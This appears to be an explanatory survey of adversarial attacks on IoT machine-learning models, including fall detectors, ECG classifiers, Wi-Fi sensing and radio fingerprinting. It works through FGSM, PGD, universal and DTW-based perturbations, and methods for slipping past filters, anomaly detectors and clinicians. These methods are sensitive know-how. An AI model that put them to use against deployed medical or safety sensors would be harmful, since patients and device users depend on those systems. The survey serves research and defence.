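# Adversarial examples against IoT systems: attacks on sensor, radio and network data, and the model weaknesses they reveal

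## What is an adversarial example, and what do IoT models take in?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is usually small. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) changed a picture of a stop sign so slightly that people still saw a stop sign, but a neural network labelled it a yield sign. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates attacks of this sort on spam filters to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found that a model's gradients can be used to find the alterations that raise its error most.

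Most of that research concerns images. The Internet of Things (IoT) refers to everyday and industrial devices that sense, compute and communicate, such as fitness bands, smart plugs and pumps with vibration sensors. Many pass their data to machine-learning models that detect falls, identify which device sent a radio packet, or detect network attacks. These models also have adversarial examples, but their inputs are sensor readings, radio signals and network traffic rather than photographs.

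### From a movement to a decision

When someone wearing a fall-detecting wristband stumbles, a microscopic mass inside the band's accelerometer shifts and changes a voltage. A converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals, say 50 times a second, and rounds each measurement to the nearest value it can store. With 12 bits covering a range from −8 g to +8 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), those values are about 0.004 g apart. Software then filters out noise, rescales the numbers and collects them in a sliding window, a fixed-length stretch of recent data that moves forward as new readings arrive. Two seconds of data on three axes make 300 numbers, which the model turns into a probability for each activity. The application calls for help if the probability of a fall is high enough.

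An attacker could act at almost any point along this path. Shaking the band or interfering with its electronics changes the reading before it reaches the converter, and the change then has to pass through the rounding, the filter and the rescaling. An attacker on the wireless link could alter readings on their way to the phone. Malware on the phone could edit the finished window, which gives by far the finest control. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* groups these attacks by layer, with fake data and captured devices at the sensing layer and attacks on data in transit at the network layer. Attacks on the models themselves fall mostly at the processing layer, which has the computing power to run the models.

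### Four kinds of data

The wristband produces a **sensor time series**, which has one number per channel at each moment. Wearables usually combine an accelerometer with a gyroscope, which measures rotation, and sometimes a magnetometer. The channels depend on each other because the sensors are all on the same moving limb. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) lists this dependence as a constraint, along with smoothness and the sensor's measuring range.

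Radio receivers start from **IQ samples**, pairs of numbers that record a signal's amplitude and phase over time. If a sample is (I, Q) = (3, 4), the amplitude is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the phase is the point's angle, about 53°. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that tell LoRa transmitters apart by tiny manufacturing flaws in each device's oscillator, mixer and amplifier. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio standard. Their software aligns the signal in time, normalises it, corrects its frequency offset, extracts the fixed opening part of the packet and converts it into a form that depends less on the surroundings. The network may therefore never receive the raw IQ samples, and a perturbation added to the radio wave goes through all of these steps before reaching it.

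**Channel state information (CSI)** is a Wi-Fi receiver's estimate of how the surroundings changed the signal on each frequency. Every packet opens with a stretch of signal, the preamble, that sender and receiver both know in advance. On one frequency the receiver gets

$$y = hx + n,$$

where x is the known preamble, n is noise and h is the effect of the channel. Dividing y by x gives an estimate of h. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, write h as a sum over the paths the signal takes through the room:

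$$h = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\, e^{-j2\pi f \tau_l}.$$

Here f is the frequency, and path l weakens the signal by a factor α and delays it by τ. A person walking across the room changes some of the paths, so h changes over time, and a model can learn which changes go with walking or falling. These inputs can be large. In one dataset used in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025), a single sample has 3 channels, 114 frequencies and 250 time steps, or 85,500 numbers.

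An attacker can also exploit the division by x. If the router adds a perturbation b to the preamble, the receiver gets h(x + b), still divides by x, and ends up with h + hb/x. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) uses this to protect people at home from devices that track their movements without consent. Cao and colleagues assume a separate transmitter elsewhere in the room, so their perturbation reaches the victim through its own channel and adds to h.

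Kim and colleagues call attacks through the radio signal "remote" and attacks that edit the model's input "digital". Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used digital attacks because a receiver's gain control and synchronisation make it very hard to compute the most damaging radio signal directly. They treat their results as an upper bound on what a real transmitter could do. This is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but a high success rate in a digital attack doesn't show that an attacker could achieve the same by radio.

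**Network-flow features** are numbers that software computes to summarise a flow, the set of packets that pass between two endpoints in one conversation. They include duration, packets sent each way, total bytes and average packet size. An intrusion detector uses these numbers to label the flow as harmless or as an attack. Some of them depend on each other. Average packet size is total bytes divided by the number of packets, so an attacker who changes only one of these three creates a combination that no real traffic could produce.

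### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the model, x the original input and y its correct label. The loss L measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; x+\delta \in C.$$

The budget ε limits the size of the change. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single number. With p = 2, it is the square root of the sum of squared changes, which corresponds to signal energy and so suits radio. The set C holds the inputs that obey the domain constraints, such as the arithmetic of the flow features. Image research can mostly use a simple C that only keeps pixel values within their range, which is one reason its methods fit IoT data badly. Some researchers instead look for the smallest δ that causes an error. In both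 versions, the correct answer has to stay the same. For example, if a change makes a fall detector report no fall, that is an error only if the wearer has fallen.

The simplest way to attack this problem takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the **fast gradient sign method (FGSM)**:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

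An attacker can use the gradient ∇ₓL to find whether raising or lowering each number in the input increases the loss. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every number by the full ε.

Suppose a toy fall detector takes just four readings in g, x = (1.0, 0.6, −0.2, 0.4), and computes the score

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 + x_4 - 0.8 = 0.4.$$

The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns that score into a 60% probability of a fall, and the wearer has fallen. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient is (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, −0.40), with signs (−1, +1, −1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the altered input is (0.9, 0.7, −0.3, 0.3). The score drops to −0.3 and the probability to 43%, so the detector reports no fall.

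The score fell by 0.7, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 7). Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the fact that this sum grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. If the detector took 300 readings with the same average absolute weight, an ε of about 0.0013 g, a third of one step of the wristband's converter, would shift the score just as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than its sensor's precision, but a linear model with enough inputs does. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel.

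**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here α is a small step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget if a step leaves it. PGD does no better than FGSM on the toy detector, because a linear model's gradient has the same signs everywhere and FGSM already finds the worst case. Real networks are nonlinear, so recomputing the gradient at each step helps. Against one of Ma and colleagues' radio-fingerprint networks, FGSM caused errors on 87.2% of packets and PGD on 96.2%.

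Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. They found many separate solutions with nearly equal loss, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from two datasets of small images, so extending the conjecture to a window of CSI is a guess.

Both methods need the input before they can compute anything, which is awkward if the input is a radio packet that hasn't arrived yet. A **universal perturbation** avoids this: it is one fixed δ that causes errors on many different inputs, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, ask for a δ that satisfies

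$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad P_x\big(f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\big) \ge r,$$

where r is the share of inputs whose label should change. Their algorithm goes through a set of sample inputs one at a time. Whenever the current δ fails on a sample, the algorithm adds the smallest extra push that moves this sample across the model's decision boundary, then shrinks δ back into the budget. Across six image networks, a single perturbation changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images that had played no part in its making.

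The attacker often can't see the target model f, and so can't compute its gradients. The usual solution is to train a **surrogate model** g to stand in for f. The attacker runs FGSM, PGD or a universal method on g, then applies the resulting δ to f, hoping that it transfers. Papernot and colleagues did this using only the labels that the target returned. They started by querying the target with a handful of inputs, trained a surrogate on the returned labels, and used its gradients to choose the next inputs to query. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the resulting examples, respectively. Papernot and colleagues attributed the transfer to similar decision boundaries, and found that the gradients of the surrogate and target correlate.

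An IoT attacker may not get labels, since someone else's receiver need not report its decisions to the attacker. Ma and colleagues therefore collect signals from their own devices, which use the same radio protocol as the target. Kim and colleagues train their surrogate on CSI they recorded beforehand.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, f(x + δ) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer t, f(x + δ) = t. For a targeted FGSM step, the attacker replaces y with t in the loss and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes use untargeted attacks on activity recognition, where any error makes the system unreliable, and targeted attacks on person identification, where the danger is that one person passes for another. Targeted attacks are usually harder, so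 a comparison of attack results between the two tasks partly reflects the choice of goal.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST describes the setting mainly as a way to test systems against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it for scores or labels. Ma and colleagues also test two intermediate cases, in which the attacker knows the network but not the training data, or the training data but not the network.

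A black-box attack on an IoT system can still require considerable knowledge of the target. Kim and colleagues point to an earlier Wi-Fi attack that used a surrogate model and needed no access to the target model, but still required the attacker to know the length and duration of the target's window and its sampling rate. Without this information, an attacker can't align a perturbation with the window. Whether an attack needs it is a better guide to the practical threat than whether the attack is called black-box.

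Jamming blocks or drowns out the signal, which leaves a sensing system without usable data and also disrupts ordinary communication. An adversarial perturbation aims to change only the model's answer while the link keeps working. Adversarial examples also differ from backdoor attacks because they work on a model that nobody has tampered with. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data and later puts it into an input. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this a trojan in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in 6G Network-Assisted IoT Systems*.

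### Budgets in decibels, and two unreliable numbers

Radio papers state budgets in decibels (dB), as a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). Gopalakrishnan and Hailes compute it from energy:

$$\mathrm{PSR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{\mathrm{PSR}/20}\,\|x\|_2.$$

A perturbation 20 dB below the signal has a tenth of its amplitude, and one 10 dB below has about 0.32 of it.

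| PSR | Amplitude relative to signal | Power relative to signal |
|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| −20 dB | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| −10 dB | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| −5 dB | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested these four budgets, but they label them by signal-to-noise ratio, without the minus sign, so 5 dB is their strongest attack and 40 dB their weakest. The toy FGSM step above is about −16 dB.

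Papers compute PSR in different ways. Ma and colleagues use the ratio of powers. Kim and colleagues average the ratio of amplitudes over time, frequency and antennas, and compare the perturbation with the transmitted preamble, not with the model's input. The choice of average matters when a perturbation comes in bursts. If its amplitude is 0.4 of the signal's in one time step out of four and zero in the rest, the average amplitude ratio is 0.1, or −20 dB, while the average power ratio is 0.04, or −14 dB.

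Papers define attack success rate in different ways. Ma and colleagues count every test signal that the model gets wrong under attack, including those it got wrong without the attack. Kim and colleagues report the relative loss of accuracy, (A₀ − A)/A₀, where A₀ is the accuracy without the attack and A the accuracy with it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count changed labels, whether or not the original label was right. If a model classifies 90 of 100 signals correctly without an attack and 45 under attack, the success rate is 55% by the first definition, 50% by the second, and anywhere from 45% to 65% by the third. An attack can also reduce a model to random guessing at a success rate below 100%. For a six-activity classifier that starts at 93% accuracy, this happens at 82% by Kim and colleagues' measure.

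## Why do attacks designed for images fit sensor and radio data badly?

In image research, limiting the change to each pixel keeps the alteration hard to see and the correct label unchanged. This limit may not ensure either for a heartbeat, a radio packet or a row of traffic statistics.

| Difference | Images | Sensor, radio and traffic data |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as unnoticeable | Viewers overlook small colour changes spread over thousands of pixels. | A plot turns each value into the height of a line, so a small change can show as a kink. Often nobody looks at the data at all. |
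| Order in time | A photograph is complete before the attack begins. | Each reading follows from the last, so sudden jumps look wrong. The attacker may have to act before later readings exist. |
| Preprocessing | Software mostly resizes and rescales by fixed rules. | Filters and per-window normalisation cancel some changes and spread others over the whole window. |
| Physical path to the model | Many attacks simply edit the image file. | A change made at the sensor or in the air passes through electronics, noise and a radio channel first. |
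| Dependence between features | Each pixel can take any value in its range. | Sensor channels share one movement, and traffic features obey arithmetic. |

Researchers have not solved these problems. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still calls attacks that respect time order and smoothness an open challenge. In radio, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, 2020) pointed out that earlier attacks had ignored the channel between attacker and receiver. An attacker who ignores the links between sensor channels produces "ghost data" that detectors reject, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026).

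### Why image noise shows on a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the voltage that a beating heart produces at the skin. Smartwatches and stick-on patches record simple ECGs, and neural networks sort the recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm) and other classes. Doctors read the same recordings as a plotted line, so ECGs are useful for studying what people notice.

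*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows two lists of numbers, drawn first as curves and then as strips of grey. The numbers are on a scale from −1 to 1, and the lists differ by 0.1 in a few places. The difference is much easier to see in the curves. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares changing one point in a series to changing a whole line of pixels in an image.

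PGD produces a particularly conspicuous pattern because it follows only the gradient's signs, which pushes many readings to the edge of the budget, at +ε or −ε. Where the sign flips between neighbouring readings, the perturbation jumps by 2ε. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) reported square waves, which hearts don't produce, on ECGs attacked with PGD.

The usual norms can't penalise this pattern, because they ignore order. Compare two perturbations of six readings:

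$$\delta_a = (0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1), \qquad \delta_b = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1).$$

They contain the same numbers, so every p-norm gives them the same size, yet δₐ zigzags and δ_b has a single step. Chen and colleagues instead measured how much the differences between neighbouring points vary:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{Var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}), \qquad i = 2, \dots, n.$$

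By this measure, δₐ scores 0.0384 and δ_b scores 0.0064, a sixth as much. The score is zero when all the differences are equal. Chen and colleagues describe that case as a constant shift, which leaves the shape of the trace intact, but a steady ramp also scores zero.

They had first considered dynamic time warping (DTW), a distance measure that stretches one series in time to match another and agrees better with human judgements of similarity. Each step of the attack took about 12 seconds with a version of DTW that has usable gradients, compared with 0.05 seconds with the smoothness measure.

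Their attack minimises the smoothness score plus a penalty that disappears once the model outputs the class the attacker chose. They took recordings that a 34-layer network had classified correctly, tried to change its output to each of the other three classes, and reported success in 99.9% of attempts. When they replaced the smoothness score with the L2 norm, they succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for every pair of classes, so favouring smoothness did not lower the success rate.

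Chen and colleagues then asked 57 people without medical training which of two altered traces looked closer to the original. In 81% of comparisons, most raters chose the smooth version over the L2 version. Three cardiologists classified 48 traces, 36 of them altered, and gave every altered trace, including the L2 ones, the same diagnosis as its original. They judged rhythm from the intervals between peaks and attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise. Because they were asked to diagnose rather than look for tampering, this is good evidence that the correct label survived but weaker evidence that nobody would become suspicious.

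### Building smoothness into the perturbation

Han and colleagues had taken a different route. Rather than penalise roughness, they made it hard for the attack to express:

$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta * K_i.$$

Here θ is a rough perturbation, each K is a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∗ replaces every value of θ with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. PGD adjusts θ, but only the averaged version is added to the trace. With the weights (¼, ½, ¼), for example, an alternating run of +1 and −1 averages to zero, while a long run of +1 passes through unchanged. Because averaging removes rapid zigzags, PGD has to find slower changes that fool the model. The weights add up to 1, so the averaged perturbation also stays within the budget on θ.

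Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network with 88% accuracy and changed its diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs it had classified correctly. Two clinical specialists then tried to tell altered traces from their originals in 100 pairs made with PGD and 100 made with a smooth attack. On average, they identified the altered trace in 95% of the PGD pairs and 62% of the smooth pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Han and colleagues call the smooth examples indistinguishable, which slightly overstates the 62% result. The specialists also judged that the altered trace and its original belonged to the same class in an average of 246.5 out of 250 pairs.

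*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2020) also showed that the smooth examples were not isolated. For one ECG, the researchers made 1,000 variants of an adversarial example by adding random noise and smoothing it again, and the network misclassified every variant.

Researchers still build on both designs several years later. *CPR* (2025), a defence for ECG models, treats Han and colleagues' smooth perturbations as a severe threat. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) reuses their smoothing. It warns that changes to raw ECGs often produce implausible waveforms, so it perturbs the model's internal representation of the signal instead.

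Gu and colleagues also try to avoid square waves, but they think people notice the flat, shifted levels. They therefore filter out low frequencies, which leaves rapid oscillation. A square wave has both flat levels and sharp edges, so removing either makes it less square. Gu and colleagues tested their attack with distance measures rather than human raters, so the evidence from people favours smooth perturbations, at least on ECGs.

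### What preprocessing does to a perturbation

Many time-series systems z-normalise each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A window with the readings (2, 2, 6, 6) has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the model receives (−1, −1, 1, 1).

An attacker who edits the model's input might add 0.1 to every value, giving (−0.9, −0.9, 1.1, 1.1). This change is small by any norm, but no raw signal can produce the resulting window, because its mean is 0.1 and a z-normalised window always has mean 0. The corresponding change to the raw readings is to add 0.2 to each, but normalisation removes it, since (2.2, 2.2, 6.2, 6.2) also becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying the readings by a positive constant has no effect either.

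Normalization alters other changes without removing them. If the attacker raises only the last reading from 6 to 7, the model receives roughly (−0.99, −0.99, 0.77, 1.21). The last value rises by only 0.21, less than the 0.5 that dividing by the original standard deviation would give. The third value falls by 0.23, although the attacker did not change that reading.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, proved that for any z-normalised window whose readings vary, even the smallest perturbation budget allows some impossible inputs. This can greatly affect measured robustness. When they attacked the normalised numbers directly, the attack appeared to fail on only 9.5% of test windows, but the failure rate rose to 76.7% once they checked the results against the real preprocessing and realistic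 noise limits.

An attacker who knows the preprocessing can compute gradients through it and search only among possible signals. Chen and colleagues kept the mean of each altered ECG at 0 and its variance at 1 for this reason. Normalization removes an upward shift of every reading if the software computes the mean and standard deviation from each window. If it uses fixed values from the training data, the shift reaches the model.

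Filters limit the attacker in a similar way. ECG devices remove slow drift below 0.05 Hz and the 50 or 60 Hz hum of mains electricity, so Chen and colleagues kept the perturbation out of those bands in a second attack, which targets signals the device is still recording. They also optimised the perturbation to work at many different time shifts. They reported 99.64% success on other recordings, but they only simulated the injection, and they required the perturbation to stay between a minimum and a maximum size.

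### Does it matter whether people notice?

Hiding a change from people matters less when nobody inspects the data. Doctors look at ECGs, but a fall detector processes the 300 numbers in a wristband's window without anyone seeing them first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the emphasis on invisible changes even for images. They searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. Subtlety can help an attacker avoid blame or continue for longer, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. For example, knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to make a self-driving car miss it than computing a subtle pattern to put on it.

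Gilmer and colleagues propose asking what the attacker has to preserve. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep it watchable, and a malware author has to keep the program working, but neither needs the result to look like the original. This is a better starting point for most IoT systems. Limiting the attacker to small changes is still useful because it makes the correct answer more likely to stay the same, but each kind of data needs a separate argument for this.

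An attack can be judged by **whether a filter or another model can detect it**, rather than by whether a person can see it. *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks* (DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley, 2020) studies a transmitter that alters its own signal so that an eavesdropper can't identify its modulation, the scheme that encodes bits in the radio wave. Earlier perturbations tended to put energy outside the signal's main frequency band, where the eavesdropper could filter it out or take it as a sign of an attack. DelVecchio and colleagues therefore trained their attack to match the signal's spectrum. The version that kept the perturbation most nearly in band also caused more bit errors for the intended receiver. Giving accurate communication more weight reduced these errors but weakened the evasion.

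*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) reviewed anomaly detectors for industrial control systems and found that each one checks at least one of three things: whether sensors agree with each other, whether readings follow from earlier ones, and whether the readings' statistics look normal.

In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect altered time series, then designed attacks to deceive both this detector and the classifier. They scored concealment as one minus the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both misses and false alarms. Concealment rose from 0.239 to 0.878, while the attack's effectiveness, calculated the same way from the classifier's F1 score, fell from 0.861 to 0.744. However, they measured concealment with the same detector they had used to design the attack,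 and a defender who retrained it on the new examples might catch many more of them.

An altered signal has **physical plausibility** if it could have come from a real body or machine. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) apply this standard to ECGs and don't try to make the perturbation invisible. They argue that doctors dismiss jittery noise as a technical fault, so they limit a universal perturbation to the amplitudes, frequencies and smoothness of a real heartbeat. It changed 82% of labels on the network it was made for and 58% on a second network. A rival method that applied the limits only after computing its perturbation changed 17% on the second network, though it did slightly better than theirs on a third.

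About 90% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of heart attack, because the perturbation imitates the raised segment of the trace that doctors look for. The diagnosis is wrong because the patient's heart is still healthy, but it may be a fair reading of the altered trace, and a doctor could make the same mistake. This is closer to forging evidence than to exploiting a weakness peculiar to the network. Even if an altered signal is plausible, its correct label may have changed.

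**Continued function** is a particularly suitable limit on δ for radio. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, also hide a transmitter's modulation from an eavesdropper. They limit δ so that the intended receiver can still decode the message, and say that visual similarity doesn't matter. The transmitter has a fixed power limit, so a stronger perturbation leaves less power for the message, and it also acts as extra noise at the receiver. The transmitter can alter only the signal it sends, and the noise that will reach the eavesdropper with that signal is unknown in advance. An attacker who interferes with somebody else's transmission has no message to protect, which Hameed and colleagues describe as a much easier problem.

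## How are adversarial examples made for classifiers of sensor time series?

The first attacks on neural networks for time series came almost unchanged from image research. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran FGSM and its iterative form, which is nearly identical to PGD, on 85 datasets from the UCR archive. This public collection includes heartbeats, engine noise and household electricity use. The only earlier attack they found on time series classifiers had fooled a nearest-neighbour classifier on one simulated dataset.

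One study trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on each dataset and set ε, the largest change allowed to any measurement, to 0.1. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% on average, and the iterative attack reduced it by 56.89%. In one dataset, the network detects engine faults from series of 500 noise measurements. FGSM lowered accuracy there by 57.9% and the iterative attack by 70.2%, enough to hide many faults. The altered series also lowered the accuracy of a second network with a different architecture, by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for the iterative attack.

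Short series were harder to attack. The second most resistant dataset records electricity demand in series of only 24 readings, and one example from it needed an ε of at least 0.3. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny changes add up, since a short series has fewer readings to change. Three of the six most resistant datasets were simulated. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed those classes around obvious shapes, which small perturbations can't disguise.

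On the engine data, FGSM became less effective at high values of ε, while the iterative attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it, so one large step can overshoot.

### Letting the signal shift in time

These attacks measured their budget by comparing readings at matching positions, so a small shift in time counts as a large change. Suppose an accelerometer records a jolt as x = (0, 0, 1, 0), and another recording has the same jolt one reading earlier, z = (0, 1, 0, 0). At 50 readings a second, the jolts are 20 milliseconds apart. The Euclidean distance between the series is √(0² + 1² + 1² + 0²) = √2, or about 1.41. The distance from x to a series with no jolt, (0, 0, 0, 0), is only 1, so deleting the jolt counts as a smaller change than moving it by one reading.

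Dynamic time warping (DTW) can pair a reading in one series with an earlier or later reading in the other. It fills a table of costs with the rule

$$M_{i,j} = \min\{M_{i-1,j-1},\; M_{i-1,j},\; M_{i,j-1}\} + d(x_i, z_j),$$

where M is a cell of the table and d is the difference between two readings. Each cell holds the cheapest total for aligning the first i readings of x with the first j readings of z. With d as the absolute difference, the two jolts give this table:

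| | z₁ = 0 | z₂ = 1 | z₃ = 0 | z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ = 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 |
| x₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | **0** |

The bottom-right cell is the DTW distance, 0. The bold cells form the alignment path, which pairs the first two readings of x with the first reading of z, the jolts with each other, and the last reading of x with the last two of z. The series with no jolt is still at distance 1 from x, because the jolt in x has nothing to match.

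Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) based an attack on this distance in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*. They first proved that a DTW budget admits everything that a Euclidean budget of the same size admits, and more. The diagonal of the table pairs readings from the same moment, so if d is the squared difference, the values of d along it add up to the squared Euclidean distance. DTW takes the path with the smallest total, and the diagonal is one of the candidates, so the DTW total can never be larger. It can be smaller, as in the example, where the diagonal adds up to 2 and the best path adds up to 0. A budget of 1 therefore excludes z under the Euclidean measure but admits it under DTW.

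The attack is targeted. It starts from a copy of the original series and uses gradient descent to minimise the sum of two terms. The first pushes the model towards the target class t:

$$L_{\text{label}} = \max\Big[\max_{y \neq t} S_y(x') - S_t(x'),\; \rho\Big].$$

Here x′ is the altered series, and S is the model's score for each class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The number ρ is negative. Once the target class leads by |ρ|, this term stops changing, and further optimisation serves to keep x′ close to x.

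The obvious second term would be the DTW distance itself, but computing it at every step is slow. Chen and colleagues had run into the same problem with ECGs. The table has as many cells as the square of the window length, and the best path changes whenever x′ changes. Belkhouja and colleagues therefore choose an alignment path P at random and keep it fixed:

$$L_{\text{DTW}} = \alpha_1\, \mathrm{dist}_P(x, x') - \alpha_2\, \mathrm{dist}_{\text{diag}}(x, x').$$

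The first distance adds up the differences along P. DTW uses the path with the smallest total, so its distance can't exceed the total along P. Keeping that total small therefore keeps the DTW distance small. The computation now grows in proportion to the window length instead of its square.

The fixed path also determines how the signal moves. If x′ starts equal to x = (0, 0, 1, 0), the bold path above pairs the jolt in x with the second reading of x′, which is 0, and the final 0 in x with the third reading of x′, which is 1, so the total is 2. The optimiser reduces the total to 0 by raising the second reading and lowering the third until x′ is (0, 1, 0, 0). Another path would shift the signal differently, so an attacker can make many distinct adversarial examples from one recording.

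Subtracting the second distance rewards x′ for differing from x when the two are compared moment by moment, which pushes the attack outside the region that Euclidean attacks search. With this term, the examples were better at fooling models that Belkhouja and colleagues had already trained to resist FGSM and PGD. The team also excluded paths that stray too far into the corners of the table, because those paths match a few readings with very many and produce signals unlike the original.

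With full access to the model, the attack produced the target label for every input on the five datasets examined most closely, which include recordings of epilepsy and racket sports. The same examples were then tested on LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a series one step at a time. The attack had not queried these models. On the racket-sports data, where the LSTM was 86% accurate, 91% of the examples received the target label. The rate was 97% on an atrial fibrillation dataset, but that is weak evidence of the attack's success because the LSTM there had classified only 26% of unaltered recordings correctly.

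Belkhouja and colleagues also tested whether limiting the Euclidean size of a perturbation preserves the correct label. In WISDM, a dataset of phone accelerometer readings for recognising activities, they found signals from different classes within a Euclidean distance of 2. FGSM and PGD needed a budget (ε) of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the series. An attack with that budget can move a signal at least as far as the distance between some signals from different activities, so the budget can't guarantee that the activity stays the same. This doesn't prove that the activity changed, because the perturbation may move the signal away from the other class.

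DTW has the opposite weakness, because it adds little distance for shifts in time even where timing carries the meaning. The cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study judged rhythm from the intervals between heartbeats, which warping can change with little effect on the DTW distance. Belkhouja and colleagues show that classes form cleaner clusters under DTW than under Euclidean distance on their benchmarks, which supports using it there, but the choice needs checking for each task. DTW can also be used just to measure how much an attack has altered a series. *TSFool* (2022) reports an average DTW distance of 0.64 between its altered series and the originals, compared with 1.17 for PGD.

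### Surviving a filter without knowing the timing

A filter can undo an attack that barely changes the original readings. FGSM and PGD often produce rapid oscillation, which a low-pass filter removes while leaving slower signals intact. In their high-frequency attack, Gu and colleagues concentrated the changes on the stretch of the series that best separates the classes and removed the lowest quarter of the frequency range from the perturbation. With full access to the models, the attack succeeded 83.7% of the time on average, and its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller than those of comparable attacks. It is especially vulnerable to filtering, because a defender who keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequency range would remove most of the attack.

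*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) confines the perturbation to frequencies that the data already contain, so a filter can't remove it without also removing the signal. The perturbation is also universal, so the attacker can play a single one on a loop without knowing when the recording will start.

They optimise v as a list of Fourier coefficients, each of which describes the strength and timing of one frequency. The objective rewards wrong answers from the model and penalises any frequency whose strength more than doubles:

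$$L_{\text{spectrum}} = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; |\mathrm{FFT}(x+v)_k| - 2\,|\mathrm{FFT}(x)_k|\big).$$

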